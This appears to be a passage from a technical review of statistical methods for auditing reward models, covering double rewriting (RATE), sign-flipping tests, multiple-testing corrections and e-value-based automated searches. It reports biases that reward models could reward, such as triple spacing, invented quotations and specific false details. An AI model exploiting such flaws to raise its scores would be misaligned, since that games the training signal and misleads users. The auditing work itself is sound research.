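Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.9, 400 pairs give a standard error of 0.045. An unpaired comparison of 400 answers with the attribute and 400 without it would give a standard error of 0.14, and would need ten times as many answers to reach 0.045.

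In the earlier example of a reward model that ignores length, an inaccurate grader would cause both regression and knockoffs to wrongly identify length as a feature the model relies on. Comparing the rewards for padded and unpadded versions of the same answers would correctly give a length effect of 0, without a grader.

### Corrected typos

A rewriter that also tidies the text can bias this estimate. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rewrite a film review full of typos so that it began with a consonant instead of a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. The typos probably account for the whole 2-point difference, but an auditor comparing the two versions could attribute it to the opening vowel.

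More data would not remove this bias, because the rewriter makes the same kind of correction each time. If these corrections raise every rewrite's score by the same amount, the bias cancels in a sample where half the answers have the attribute, because rewriting removes the attribute from that half and adds it to the other. The bias does not cancel if one half has more typos to correct.

### Rewriting twice

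Reber and colleagues propose RATE, which rewrites the answer a second time to restore the attribute and compares the two rewrites. If the rewriter corrects the answer's typos both times, the typos no longer affect the difference.

Write $\text{Re}(y,w)$ for a rewrite of answer $y$ that sets the attribute to $w$. The estimated effect for one answer is

$$\delta_i=\begin{cases}r\big(x_i,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,0),1)\big)-r\big(x_i,\text{Re}(y_i,0)\big) & \text{if } y_i \text{ has the attribute},\\[4pt] r\big(x_i,\text{Re}(y_i,1)\big)-r\big(x_i,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,1),0)\big) & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

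Averaging $\delta_i$ over all answers estimates the average causal effect. Averaging over only the answers that have the attribute, or only those that lack it, estimates the effect for that group. In the film review, the rewrite of the rewrite scored −5.6, so $\delta_i$ is 0.

To show when this works, Reber and colleagues divide an answer's properties into the target attribute $W$, properties $Z$ that the rewriter never changes, and properties $\xi$ that it may change. They make two assumptions:

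1. Each rewrite draws $\xi$ afresh from the same distribution, whichever way it changes $W$.
2. The score is a sum, $r=a(W,Z)+b(\xi)$, apart from its dependence on the prompt.

For an answer with the attribute, the two rewrites then score $a(0,Z)+b(\xi')$ and $a(1,Z)+b(\xi'')$. Since $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ have the same distribution, subtracting the first score from the second cancels the $b$ terms on average and leaves the causal effect, $a(1,Z)-a(0,Z)$. With a single rewrite, the estimate would also contain the difference between $b(\xi)$ for the original and the average of $b(\xi')$.

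### Experiments with a known answer

Reber and colleagues tested RATE where they could be fairly sure of the true effect. In the experiment behind the film review, they added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel and varied the share of misspelt words. There is no obvious reason for the first letter to affect a reward model's score, so its effect should stay near zero. The simple difference in means and the single-rewrite estimate both became more negative as the typos increased, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

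They then replaced the reward model with DistilBERT, a small network trained to classify sentiment, and estimated the effect of length on its output. They drew samples of about 9,000 film reviews, increasing the correlation between length and sentiment from zero until every positive review was long and every negative one short. As the correlation grew, the difference in means changed greatly, while estimates from single rewrites began near zero and became slightly more negative. RATE's estimates were also near zero and did not drift.

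A third experiment used a real effect. The researchers expected ArmoRM, an open reward model, to favour helpful answers, and they varied the correlation between helpfulness and complexity in the sample. The difference in means rose with the correlation, while both rewriting methods gave nearly constant estimates, and RATE's varied less. This shows that RATE is stable, but not that its estimate is the right size, because nobody knew the true effect of helpfulness.

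An auditor can run the same check by introducing a correlation between the target attribute and something the rewriter tends to change. If the estimate changes, the rewriting errors are not cancelling out. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

### Smaller length effects in real reward models

RATE produced the earlier finding that length affects several leading reward models much less than the difference in means suggests. These models were among the best-scoring on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. RATE also gave much smaller effects than the difference in means for complexity and helpfulness, and larger ones for sentiment. One of the models, OffsetBias, came from an effort to remove biases such as length from an earlier model, FsfairX. The difference in means makes that effort look more successful than RATE does. Reber and colleagues add that the effort may have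 introduced a penalty for complexity.

The length estimate depends on how GPT-4o lengthens text. It often rewords and elaborates on what is already there, whereas adding new, relevant examples could have a larger effect.

### When the errors do not cancel

Reber and colleagues publish examples where RATE works and examples where it doesn't. The scores for the film review and the other three answers below come from different reward models, so they can be compared only within a row.

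| Attribute and answer | Original | Rewrite | Rewritten back | Single-rewrite estimate | RATE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter: film review with typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Length: why shaking limbs after a stretch feels good | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.138 | +0.013 | −0.011 |
| Sentiment: what a criminal justice degree prepares people for | 0.107 | 0.039 | 0.109 | +0.068 | +0.070 |
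| Helpfulness: five hit songs of the early 2000s | 0.102 | 0.059 | 0.068 | +0.043 | +0.009 |

In the length example, the final version is short, like the original, but scores higher. The rewriter improved the prose and removed a messy link. Comparing the original with a single rewrite attributes the effect of those changes to length. RATE instead compares the two rewritten versions, and the longer one scores lower.

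The helpfulness example violates the first assumption. GPT-4o made the list of songs unhelpful by deleting the songs. When asked to make the result helpful again, it added a friendly phrase but no songs. The rewriter can easily remove information but often cannot restore it, so its errors depend on the direction of the rewrite. Seven of eight randomly chosen helpfulness examples began as helpful answers. Across those seven, the average effect is 0.038 with single rewrites and almost exactly zero with RATE. Seven examples are too few to estimate the effect, but they suggest that part of the drop in the helpfulness effect comes from the rewriter failing to restore what it removed.

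In the sentiment example, GPT-4o made the answer negative by changing a statement about what the degree enables people to do into one about what it doesn't enable them to do. This also made the answer false, and the second rewrite made it true again. Both the RATE and single-rewrite estimates of the effect of sentiment therefore include the drop in reward from the factual error.

*RewardExplainer* (2026), which learns explanations of reward models from edited answers, provides more evidence that the direction of an edit matters. GPT-5-mini rated the quality of direct rewrites at an average of 9.38 out of 10 when they added an attribute and 7.97 when they removed one. The paper's own procedure, which uses evidence to guide the edit, narrowed the gap by raising these averages to 9.60 and 9.32. However, a language model's ratings don't prove that nothing else changed.

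The first assumption also fails if the second rewrite polishes the answer further. Suppose every rewrite adds 0.2 to the score and the attribute has no effect. RATE then estimates +0.2 for answers that originally had the attribute and −0.2 for those that lacked it. These estimates cancel if half the answers had the attribute, but if 80% did, the overall estimate is +0.12. An auditor should therefore report the two groups separately.

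Formality could violate the second assumption. Suppose formal wording adds 1 point to a clean answer, while typos subtract 2 points from a formal answer and only 0.5 from a casual one. On answers with typos, formality lowers the score by 0.5. A rewriter that corrects typos in both directions would give a RATE estimate of +1, which is correct for clean text but has the wrong sign for the answers the auditor started with.

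Even a small consistent error in the rewrites can produce a false positive in a large sample. *VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to calibrate language models that grade answers, separates the intended change from accidental changes to what the grader should measure, other unintended changes, and noise. It requires the unwanted changes to be small compared with the intended one. An auditor testing for zero effect can't rely on this standard, because any bias is large compared with an effect of zero. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.9 and the rewriter adds a bias of 0.02, a test on about 7,800 prompts will give a false positive half the time when the true effect is zero. The auditor should therefore test against a minimum effect size set in advance, as when removing latents. Edits that reword the answer without changing the attribute can help set that minimum.

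Reber and colleagues recommend reading the rewrites and revising the instructions until they work. The auditor should do this on separate prompts and without seeing the scores. Otherwise, the auditor may end up choosing instructions because they produce a significant result.

### Reward Auditor

Some audits test whether harmless edits affect a reward model's choice between two answers. *reWordBench*, by Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, tests reward models with edits that preserve either the meaning of the text or the ranking of the answers. Reward Auditor, by Zang and colleagues, is a significance test built around the same idea.

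For each prompt with a better answer $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, they compute the Bradley–Terry probability that the better answer wins, $M_i=\sigma(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-))$. They call this the model's confidence. They edit the text, compute the new confidence $M_i'$, and take the difference $\Delta_i=M_i-M_i'$, which is positive if the edit lowered confidence. With $N$ pairs, a mean difference $\bar\Delta$ and a standard deviation $s_\Delta$, the test statistic and effect size are

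$$t=\frac{\bar\Delta}{s_\Delta/\sqrt N},\qquad e=\frac{\bar\Delta}{s_\Delta}.$$

A sign-flipping test, a kind of paired permutation test, turns $t$ into a p-value:

1. Multiply each difference by +1 or −1 at random and recompute $t$.
2. Repeat this $B$ times and count the values at least as large as the real one. Call the count $c$.
3. Report $p=(c+1)/(B+1)$.

Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models with ten kinds of edit. Some were language models that judge answers or whose probabilities supply the score. The table counts the models marked for a significant loss of confidence on the chat questions of RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs.

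| Edit to the prompt | Models marked | Edit to the answers | Models marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks for emphasis | 2 | Longer, more detailed version | 4 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | 3 | Markdown structure | 9 |
| Random username | 12 | Synonyms | 20 |
| Random web link | 13 | Translation | 22 |
| Typing errors | 11 | Translation with added structure | 11 |

According to the published summary, 21 of the 26 models fail to remain suitable under both prompt and answer edits. The detailed results differ, marking 22 models for at least one edit and only 15 for edits of both kinds. By either count, most models lost confidence under some edit. Models were much more stable on maths and code than on chat and safety questions.

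The results also depend on the prompts. Lengthening the answers significantly lowered the confidence of 4 models on RM-Bench's chat questions but of 20 models on RewardBench's. An auditor who used only the RM-Bench questions could have concluded that nearly all the models are robust to longer answers.

These tests do not directly measure whether a reward model rewards an attribute. The definition allows an edit to change both answers. If lengthening both adds 1 point to each score, the gap between the scores stays the same and so does the model's confidence, even though the model rewards length. The tests also flag only drops in confidence. They did not flag ArmoRM on one set of safety questions, where adding Markdown structure raised its confidence by 1.9 standard deviations of the paired differences.

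### Sign flipping requires symmetry

Flipping signs is valid if, under the null hypothesis, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever its size. Zang and colleagues state this as an assumption, but their null hypothesis is only that the mean difference is zero, which doesn't guarantee it. An appendix gives a different null hypothesis, that confidence has the same distribution before and after the edit, but this doesn't guarantee it either. Suppose confidence changes from 0.2 to 0.4 on one pair, from 0.4 to 0.9 on another, and from 0.9 to 0.2 on a third. The same three values occur before and after the edit, but the differences (before minus after) are −0.2, −0.5 and 0.7, which are not symmetric around zero.

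As an extreme example, suppose an edit lowers confidence by 0.1 on 90% of pairs and raises it by 0.9 on the other 10%, so the average change is zero. With 129 pairs, the sign-flipping test at the 5% level would report a loss of confidence in about 9% of samples. If the edit instead raised confidence slightly on most pairs and lowered it sharply on a few, the test would report a loss in about 3%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes these departures from 5% shrink as the sample grows, so they should be small with thousands of pairs.

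Zang and colleagues show that the differences are often far from normal, and cite this as their reason to avoid a t-test. But their normality test detects both skewness and heavy tails, and skewness is also a problem for sign flipping, which assumes the differences are symmetric. They also check their p-values against the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which makes the same assumption. The two agree closely under every edit, with rank correlations above 0.85, whereas the t-test's p-values sometimes have no correlation with Wilcoxon's. This is puzzling because sign flipping used the same $t$ statistic, and with more than 100 pairs it should give nearly the same p-values as a one-sided t-test. The t-test may have been two-sided or used different samples.

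### Which marks survive correction?

Ten tests on a model with no weaknesses would produce at least one false mark about 40% of the time if the tests were independent. Zang and colleagues therefore describe a grouped Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It finds the largest $k$ for which at least $k$ tests satisfy

$$p_i\le\frac{\alpha k}{L\,\hat w_i},$$

where $L$ is the number of tests and $\hat w_i$ is an estimate of how likely hypothesis $i$ is to be null. A group of edits that seems to contain many real effects gets smaller weights and looser thresholds. The supporting theorem bounds the false discovery rate, but for ten tests at the 5% level the bound exceeds 100% even under the most favourable conditions, so it guarantees nothing here.

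The paper defines its significance marks only by p-value and does not say whether the p-values are corrected, but they appear to be. Accuracy on the chat questions changes in steps of 1/129, which implies 129 pairs. With that many pairs, an effect size of 0.192 has an uncorrected p-value of about 0.016, yet one result with this effect size has no mark. More than ten other unmarked results would also pass an uncorrected 5% test. Converting the effect sizes to approximate p-values and applying the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to each model's ten tests reproduces the marks for 25 of the 26 models.

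The exception is Qwen3-8B, which has a mark for an effect of 0.109 although its uncorrected p-value is about 0.11. Leaving it out would not change the overall conclusion. If none of the models had a weakness and the corrected tests worked as intended, we would expect at most one or two of the 26 to have a mark, but 22 do.

### A tolerance taken from the results

Reward Auditor labels a model unsuitable if $p$ is below the significance level and the effect size exceeds a tolerance $m$. The second condition is meant to rule out losses too small to matter. But the effect size is $t/\sqrt N$, so with 129 pairs, an uncorrected p-value below 0.05 is nearly equivalent to an effect size above about 0.15.

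When Zang and colleagues later trained language models, they set the tolerance $m$ to the largest non-significant effect among their ten models, so a significant effect exceeds it almost automatically. A useful tolerance has to come from outside the data, such as a loss of 0.05 in the probability of choosing the better answer. With $m$ in that unit, the auditor can use $(\bar\Delta-m)/(s_\Delta/\sqrt N)$ to test whether the true loss, and not just the estimate, exceeds the tolerance.

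### Ten reward models and later training

To test whether these losses matter in practice, Zang and colleagues chose five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk. With each, they trained one language model on clean prompts and another on edited prompts, encouraging the second to write answers in the edited styles. GPT-5 then compared the two models' answers and was told to ignore style, formatting and language. The higher a reward model's risk, the less often the language model trained on edited prompts tended to win (rank correlation −0.881).

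Choosing models from the two ends of the range makes a strong correlation easier to get. Suppose all five low-risk models did better than all five high-risk ones, but risk was unrelated to performance within each group. The correlation would still average −0.76, and it would be about as strong as the reported one 7% to 10% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that the extremes differ, but it provides little evidence about models in between.

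The change in accuracy after the edits had a correlation of only −0.261 with the win rates. Zang and colleagues conclude that their measure predicts training outcomes far better than accuracy does. However, they chose the ten models to differ widely on their measure, not on accuracy. A fair comparison would use all 26 models or a random sample.

### Edits that change quality

Translation was the most common cause of failure, but it is doubtful that a reward model should ignore it. The published example translates an answer to an English question into Chinese, which the person who asked may not be able to read. Translation can also blur the difference in quality between two answers, and a model should then be less confident. The result shows that reward models respond to translation, but it doesn't establish that this is a mistake.

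Other examples change the facts. One answer correctly says that if a month begins on a Monday, the 23rd is a Tuesday, but the lengthened version makes an arithmetic mistake and says Wednesday. In the synonym example, the original answer wrongly describes a Danish pork dish as roast beef, and the edited version removes the error. If such changes are common in the full dataset, some of the apparent weaknesses are cases where the reward model correctly responded to an edit that made the answer better or worse. An auditor should check the facts in a random sample of edited answers before interpreting the p-values.

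### Attributes that cannot change alone

Some attributes can't change without changing others. An auditor can't correct a wrong answer without changing its content, and can hardly add detail without making the answer longer. The auditor can still measure how an edit changes the score, but has to decide which of the accompanying changes to count as part of the attribute's effect.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses edited answers to train reward models, defines an ideal edit as one that changes a single attribute and whatever that attribute affects. Under this definition, the effect of adding an example includes the effect of the extra words. Reber and colleagues require everything else to stay the same, so their ideal edit would have to cut words elsewhere. The effect of adding an example may be positive under one definition and negative under the other. The rubrics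 paper treats the ideal edit as intractable to generate and approximates it with language models.

An attribute may also have no clear opposite in a particular answer. When Reber and colleagues tried to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, the result was a question about folding them so that they were "annoyingly the same size". They therefore used only datasets where the attribute was well defined, which makes the estimate more meaningful but limits it to answers of that kind.

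Odd sentences like this are probably rare in reward models' training data, and a score on unfamiliar text may not predict scores on ordinary answers. RATE compares one rewrite with another, which makes the two versions more alike, but neither is an original answer from a user or a language model. Its estimate therefore describes how the reward model scores the rewriter's prose. Repeating the test with a different rewriter would show how much the estimate depends on that prose, and testing human-written pairs would show whether the effect also exists outside machine-edited text.

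## How can an automated search for biases limit its false findings?

A language model can now run most of an audit. It reads scored answers, proposes attributes that the reward model might favour, tests them with edited answers, and uses the results to propose better ones. Such a search can go through thousands of attributes, but the number and content of its tests depend on earlier results, so the auditor has no fixed list of tests to correct for. One remedy is to let the search run freely and then test its final list of attributes on new data. The other is to use a measure of evidence that stays valid while the search continues.

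### A search in three stages

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched for biases in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model that led a public benchmark at the time. They call an attribute a bias if the reward model favours it and a judge does not. The judge was the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, used in place of people. Let $R$ be the attribute's average causal effect on the reward, and $J$ the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the version with the attribute, counting a tie as half. A bias has $R>0$ and $J<0.5$.

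The researchers wrote 20 topics, such as requests to confirm a conspiracy theory, and had a language model generate prompts for each. Six open language models answered the prompts. Another model then read the answers with their rewards and listed attributes that might explain the differences in reward. The researchers inverted the rewards they showed this model, so the highest-scoring answers appeared to score lowest, which encouraged it to look for undesirable attributes.

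This gave 64 candidates per topic. In each round, GPT-5 mini edited answers to add each attribute, and the researchers estimated $R$ and $J$ on 16 or 32 prompts. They kept the 16 attributes with the best combinations of high $R$ and low $J$, and a language model wrote four variations of each. After five rounds, the search had gone through 320 candidates per topic, of which ten remained.

| Stage | Prompts | Rewriting models | Rule for keeping an attribute | Error it guards against |
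|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 16 or 32 per round | GPT-5 mini | Best combinations of $R$ and $J$ | Missing a bias |
| Validation | Held out from the search | Three, pooled | Both p-values below 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction within the topic | Attributes that did well in the search by chance |
| Test | New | Three, tested separately | Both p-values below 0.01 after a second correction | Chance results that passed validation, and effects of a single rewriting model |

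The validation stage can still let false findings through. It corrects for the ten attributes within each topic but not for the 20 topics, so on average up to one topic could contain a false finding. Pooling may also make the p-values too small. The three models edited the same answers, and on the test set the reward changes from any two models' edits had a correlation of about 0.5. If the pooled test treated these changes as independent, a test at a corrected level of 0.5% would have a true error rate of about 3.4%.

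Wang and colleagues then removed near-duplicates and attributes that people would not mind, which left 17 candidates in seven topics. Neither this manual step nor the weaknesses of the validation stage could bias the final p-values, because the test prompts were new. Ten candidates, in five topics, passed. Of the other seven, two failed because the reward model showed no clear preference, three because the judge did not disfavor the attribute, and two for both reasons. For example, ending an answer with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9, but the judge showed no preference either way.

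### Requiring two of three rewriting models to agree

Any one rewriting model may change more than the target attribute. Wang and colleagues therefore count a preference as real only if it appears with at least two of the three models. The null hypothesis is that it appears with one at most. Sort the three p-values as $p_{(1)}\le p_{(2)}\le p_{(3)}$. The partial conjunction p-value is

$$p_{\text{pc}}=2\,p_{(2)}.$$

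The second-smallest p-value matters because the smallest could come from the one model with a real effect. If exactly one model has a real effect, $p_{(2)}$ can be at most $t$ only if at least one of the other two p-values is at most $t$, which has a chance of at most $2t$. If none of the three has a real effect, at least two of the three p-values must be at most $t$, which has a chance of at most $1.5t$. Neither bound requires the p-values to be independent, which is important when all three models edit the same answers.

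One candidate was long, multi-sentence bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos. GPT-5 mini's edits raised the reward by 6.37, but the other two models' edits raised it by only 0.27 and 0.99. The candidate failed despite the large average increase of 2.54, because its second-smallest p-value, about 0.0026, becomes 0.088 when doubled and multiplied by 17.

The same calculation shows that the final stage corrects for 17 tests. One passage of the appendix describes a correction within each topic, but another says that the p-values are multiplied by 17. The TikTok topic had two candidates, so a correction within the topic would have given a p-value of about 0.01 instead of the published 0.088. Recalculating several other p-values from the published effects and intervals also gives a factor of 17. The stage therefore controls the family-wise error rate at 1% across all 17 candidates, if the individual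 tests are valid. Requiring candidates to pass both the reward model's test and the judge's needs no further correction, for the reason given earlier for latents and their names.

Using two extra rewriting models was worthwhile. The search had used only GPT-5 mini, and that model's edits produced the largest reward change for 12 of the 17 candidates, compared with about six expected by chance. The search may therefore have selected attributes that do well partly because of how GPT-5 mini writes them, although GPT-5 mini may also just make stronger edits. Requiring all three models to agree would have been even stricter, and four of the ten confirmed biases would then have failed on the reward alone.

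The test cannot detect an error that all three rewriting models share. In several of the published examples, the rewrite adds a sentence to a one-line refusal, which makes the answer longer and less curt as well as adding the attribute. Adding an unrelated sentence of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from the attribute. Each claim also depends on Claude's judgment that the attribute is undesirable. One confirmed "bias" is advising people distressed by a conspiracy theory to see a mental health professional, which not everyone would call a fault.

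### Triple spaces and invented quotations

The search found its strangest confirmed bias, a preference for three spaces between words, by accident. One sampled answer about politics contained a typo, so the search first tested spelling errors, which lowered the reward. Among the variations it tried next, repeated words also lowered the reward, but extra spacing raised it, and the search then tried triple spacing. On the test set, triple spacing raised the reward by 1.00 to 1.27, depending on the rewriting model, but the judge preferred the triple-spaced answer only 2% of the time.

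Wang and colleagues then measured the effect of triple spacing on all 20 topics. It was clearly positive in 11, clearly negative in seven and uncertain in two. It ranged from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails, with an unweighted average over the topics of only +0.07. There is therefore good evidence that this reward model favours triple spacing in answers about politics, but not that it does so in general. The effect of lists also depended on the prompt. The reward model showed no preference for them on a broad mixture of prompts but a strong one on requests for how-to guides.

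Another confirmed bias appeared in questions about events that never happened. Adding a short invented quotation from a named official or agency raised the reward by 1.10 to 1.29. In one example, the quotation was a denial from a made-up editor, added to an answer that declined to discuss a newspaper's corrections. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader bias, so before seeing the test results they wrote a more general attribute: specific false details that are not obviously wrong. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52, about twice as much as the quotations did, but the judge preferred them only 16% of the time.

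A search can return a true statement that describes the bias too narrowly. Error rates do not measure this problem, because the statement is not false. An auditor can also test broader and narrower versions of each description, as long as the correction for multiple testing includes them all.

### What the search misses

None of these stages measures how many biases the search missed. To study this, Wang and colleagues planted biases toward three attributes that a program can detect: opening with a word like "Sure", section headings, and lists. They used the same model as both the reward model and the judge, adding a bonus for the attribute to its scores in the first role and subtracting the same amount in the second. They also added random noise to represent everything else that affects a score.

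The first step of the search often proposed the planted attribute even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. It did best when many of the sampled answers had the attribute and many lacked it. Each setting had only ten runs, so an observed success rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 76%. The experiment also tested only the first proposals, not the later rounds.

A search cannot get a candidate attribute directly from sampled answers if none of them has it. Almost none of the original answers had triple spaces, so the search found that bias only by varying an earlier candidate. This suggests that later rounds help, and a five-round search found more biases than a single-round search that tested 320 candidates. But Wang and colleagues ran each version only once, and they say firm conclusions need more runs.

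### Evidence that can accumulate

The design above needs a clear end to the search, but an auditor would often rather test a little, drop the unpromising attributes and test the promising ones more. Ordinary p-values are not valid under this procedure. An auditor who runs a z-test after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, has a 14% chance of a false finding when there is no effect.

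E-values, the measure of evidence used earlier to combine several knockoff runs, do allow it. An e-value is like the money an auditor has after betting 1 dollar against the null hypothesis at fair or unfavourable odds. If the null hypothesis is true, the auditor ends with at most 1 dollar on average and, by Markov's inequality, has at most a 5% chance of ending with 20 dollars or more. A large sum is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis.

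An auditor can convert a p-value into an e-value with the formula

$$E=\kappa\,p^{\kappa-1},$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant between 0 and 1, chosen in advance. The formula works because its average is exactly 1 when $p$ is uniform between 0 and 1. With $\kappa=0.5$ it becomes $0.5/\sqrt p$. A p-value of 0.01 gives 5, a p-value of 0.0001 gives 50, and a p-value of 1 gives 0.5, a loss of half the stake.

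The auditor can then combine evidence across batches of new prompts by multiplying their e-values. Suppose three batches give p-values of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.01. The corresponding e-values are 5, 1.12 and 5, and their product is 28. This product is still a valid e-value because, under the null hypothesis, each batch's e-value is at most 1 on average, whatever the earlier results were. The auditor may look at the running product after every batch and stop at any time.

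### The e-BH rule

The e-BH rule is the version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values, and the same rule that selected features from several knockoff runs. With $K$ hypotheses and a target rate $\alpha$, it accepts the largest group of $k$ findings whose e-values are all at least $K/(\alpha k)$. This controls the false discovery rate however the e-values depend on one another, a guarantee that Benjamini–Hochberg lacks. The guarantee matters when a language model proposes many versions of one idea, because their e-values are likely to be dependent.

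With $\kappa=0.5$, a p-value of 0.0001 gives an e-value of 50. If two of ten hypotheses have this e-value and the target is 10%, the cutoff for two findings is $10/(0.1\times 2)=50$, so the rule accepts both. If only one has it and the other e-values are small, the rule accepts nothing, because the cutoff for a single finding is 100.

Benjamini–Hochberg would have accepted that single finding easily, since its strictest threshold here is a p-value of 0.01. An e-value of 100 requires a p-value of 0.000025 or less, which is 400 times stricter. Converting to e-values would also lose findings among the 17 candidates in the Skywork study. Applied to the larger of each candidate's two p-values, before the correction for 17 tests, Benjamini–Hochberg would accept at least 14 candidates at a 10% target. At the same target, e-BH with $\kappa=0.5$ would accept ten, the same ten that passed the study's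 much stricter error rate of 1%. P-values are therefore the better choice for an auditor with a fixed list and one round of data.

### How often language-model auditors are wrong

Madras and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used e-values to check audits of models that generate text or images. They tried five common methods in which a language model looks for patterns in another model's behaviour, none of which includes a statistical test. The simplest prompts the target model to describe itself, and the most elaborate gives an agent a research log and lets it choose its own queries. The tasks included finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and image prompts for which a model draws too many right-handed people.

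Nobody has a list of a model's true behaviours to check findings against, so the researchers retested each finding on 100 new queries and computed a p-value. The p-values of false findings should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so half of them should be above 0.5. True findings rarely have p-values that large. The researchers can therefore estimate the share of findings that are false by doubling the share with p-values above 0.5.

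By this measure, the five methods had false discovery rates of 0.4 to 0.95. The rate also depended heavily on the model running the audit. In the recipe task, about 83% of one method's findings were false with a Gemini model as the auditor, compared with 8% with a Claude model.

Madras and colleagues then used half of each method's query budget to search and the other half to test its findings with e-BH. This brought the rates of false findings close to the 10% target, with averages of 2% or less on the text tasks and 7% to 19% on the image tasks. The researchers suggest that the higher figures come from hypotheses too vague to test properly. The methods also lost about 36% of their true findings on average, partly because they had less budget for searching and partly because the e-BH cutoffs are strict.

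### Adapting to the number of hypotheses

Some of the strictness comes from $K$, which the auditor must fix before starting. A budget of 100 batches could cover up to 100 hypotheses, so $K$ has to be 100 even if the auditor ends up testing 20 of them several times each. Five findings would then each need an e-value of at least 200, compared with 40 if $K$ were 20.

Setting $K$ to the number of hypotheses actually tested is not generally valid, because that number can depend on the e-values. Suppose that no hypothesis is true, and that the $n$th e-value is $10n$ with probability $1/(10n)$ and zero otherwise, so its average is 1. The auditor stops at the first e-value above zero and sets $K$ to the number tested so far. At a 10% target, the cutoff for a single finding is then $10n$, so the auditor reports a false finding. If the auditor tests at most ten hypotheses, this happens 26% of the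 time.

Madras and colleagues designed DISCO to make the smaller $K$ usable. In each round, the auditor chooses an old or new hypothesis, sends a batch of queries to the target model, and multiplies the new e-value into the running product for that hypothesis. Two restrictions limit how the results can influence the number of hypotheses:

- A hypothesis leaves the search once its product reaches a cap or it has used its allowance of batches. In the main experiments the cap was 50 and the allowance was three.
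- When choosing what to test next, the auditor sees only a coarse range for each product, such as "below the cap". It does not see the exact value or the target model's outputs.

Given these ranges, the exact e-value of a false hypothesis carries no information about how many others the auditor tested. The method can then use the number tested, $K_{\text{obs}}$, at the price of a small adjustment. If $\bar K$ is the largest possible number of hypotheses, the guarantee is

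$$\text{FDR}\le\alpha\,E_A+\bar K\,P_H.$$

Here $E_A$ is the average product of a true null hypothesis that never reaches the cap, and $P_H$ is the chance that a true null hypothesis reaches it. The auditor can compute both by simulation before starting and lower $\alpha$ to meet the target. A second version of the guarantee, which uses the number of batches each hypothesis received, is often tighter but applies only if no true null hypothesis reached the cap. In the experiments, the chance that one did was about 3%.

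DISCO found an average of 7.1 true behaviours on the text tasks and 6.9 on the image tasks, compared with 4.4 and 4.1 for a similar method that fixes $K$ in advance. DISCO's estimated false discovery rate averaged about 1% or less. The counts do not measure how varied or interesting the findings were. For example, thirteen prompts that all produce right-handed people may amount to a single discovery.

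### Using DISCO on a reward model

DISCO's guarantee would need some care with reward models, because a reward model always gives the same answer the same score, whereas a generative model can answer the same prompt differently each time. All the randomness therefore has to come from new prompts and answers. If an auditor scored the same edited answers three times and got a p-value of 0.01 each time, multiplying the three e-values of 5 would give a combined e-value of 125, even though the repeats added no evidence.

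The p-values must also have a known distribution when the null hypothesis is true. A t-test on score changes meets this requirement only approximately, and the approximation is worst for very small p-values, which produce the largest e-values. An auditor could instead count how often the edit raises the score. If it rises in 25 of 30 pairs, the exact one-sided p-value is 0.00016 and the e-value is 39. This tests whether the edit raises the score in more than half of cases, which is different from testing whether its average effect is positive.

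DISCO's restriction on what the auditor sees would be the hardest to accept, because the search by Wang and colleagues uses candidates' measured effects to improve them. Madras and colleagues also ran a version that shows the auditor exact e-values and outputs but uses a stricter cutoff to compensate. On the text tasks, this version found 5.3 true behaviours on average, compared with 8.9 for the restricted version. The difference was small on the image tasks.

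For most reward models, searching freely and then testing a short fixed list on new prompts is simpler, because scoring takes little compute. Sequential testing makes more sense when each comparison needs a human or an expensive judge, as in the Skywork study, where calls to the Claude judge were the main cost. To test sequentially with a judge, an auditor can compute one e-value for the reward model's preference and another for the judge's, then apply ordinary e-BH to the smaller of the two. This works because the smaller e-value still averages at most 1 if either half of the claim is false.

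### Significance tests that answer another question

Some automated searches run significance tests but do not control an error rate for their findings. *RewardExplainer* trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. To check an explanation such as "restates the question first", it adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. In the best of nine settings, 48% of the trained model's explanations passed, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's explanations of the same reward model.

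Almost any edit moves the score a little. If an irrelevant edit is equally likely to raise or lower it, and the two edits are independent, an irrelevant explanation passes a quarter of the time. If real explanations also always pass, a pass rate of 48% would mean that about 35% of the passing explanations passed by chance. These assumptions are rough, but they show why a pass on one pair of answers is weak evidence.

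The study's main comparisons are between RewardExplainer and other ways of producing explanations, and all have p-values below 0.05. They show that RewardExplainer is better on average, but not that any particular explanation is true. The study also lists six suspected biases in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, including padding and confident wording, based on 50 pairs of answers, but gives no error rate for the list.

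The list has some indirect support. The researchers wrote the six behaviours into rejected answers and trained the reward model further on the resulting pairs. Its accuracy on a test of resistance to such behaviours rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, while the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%. The list as a whole was therefore useful, but one or two of its entries could be wrong without changing this result much.

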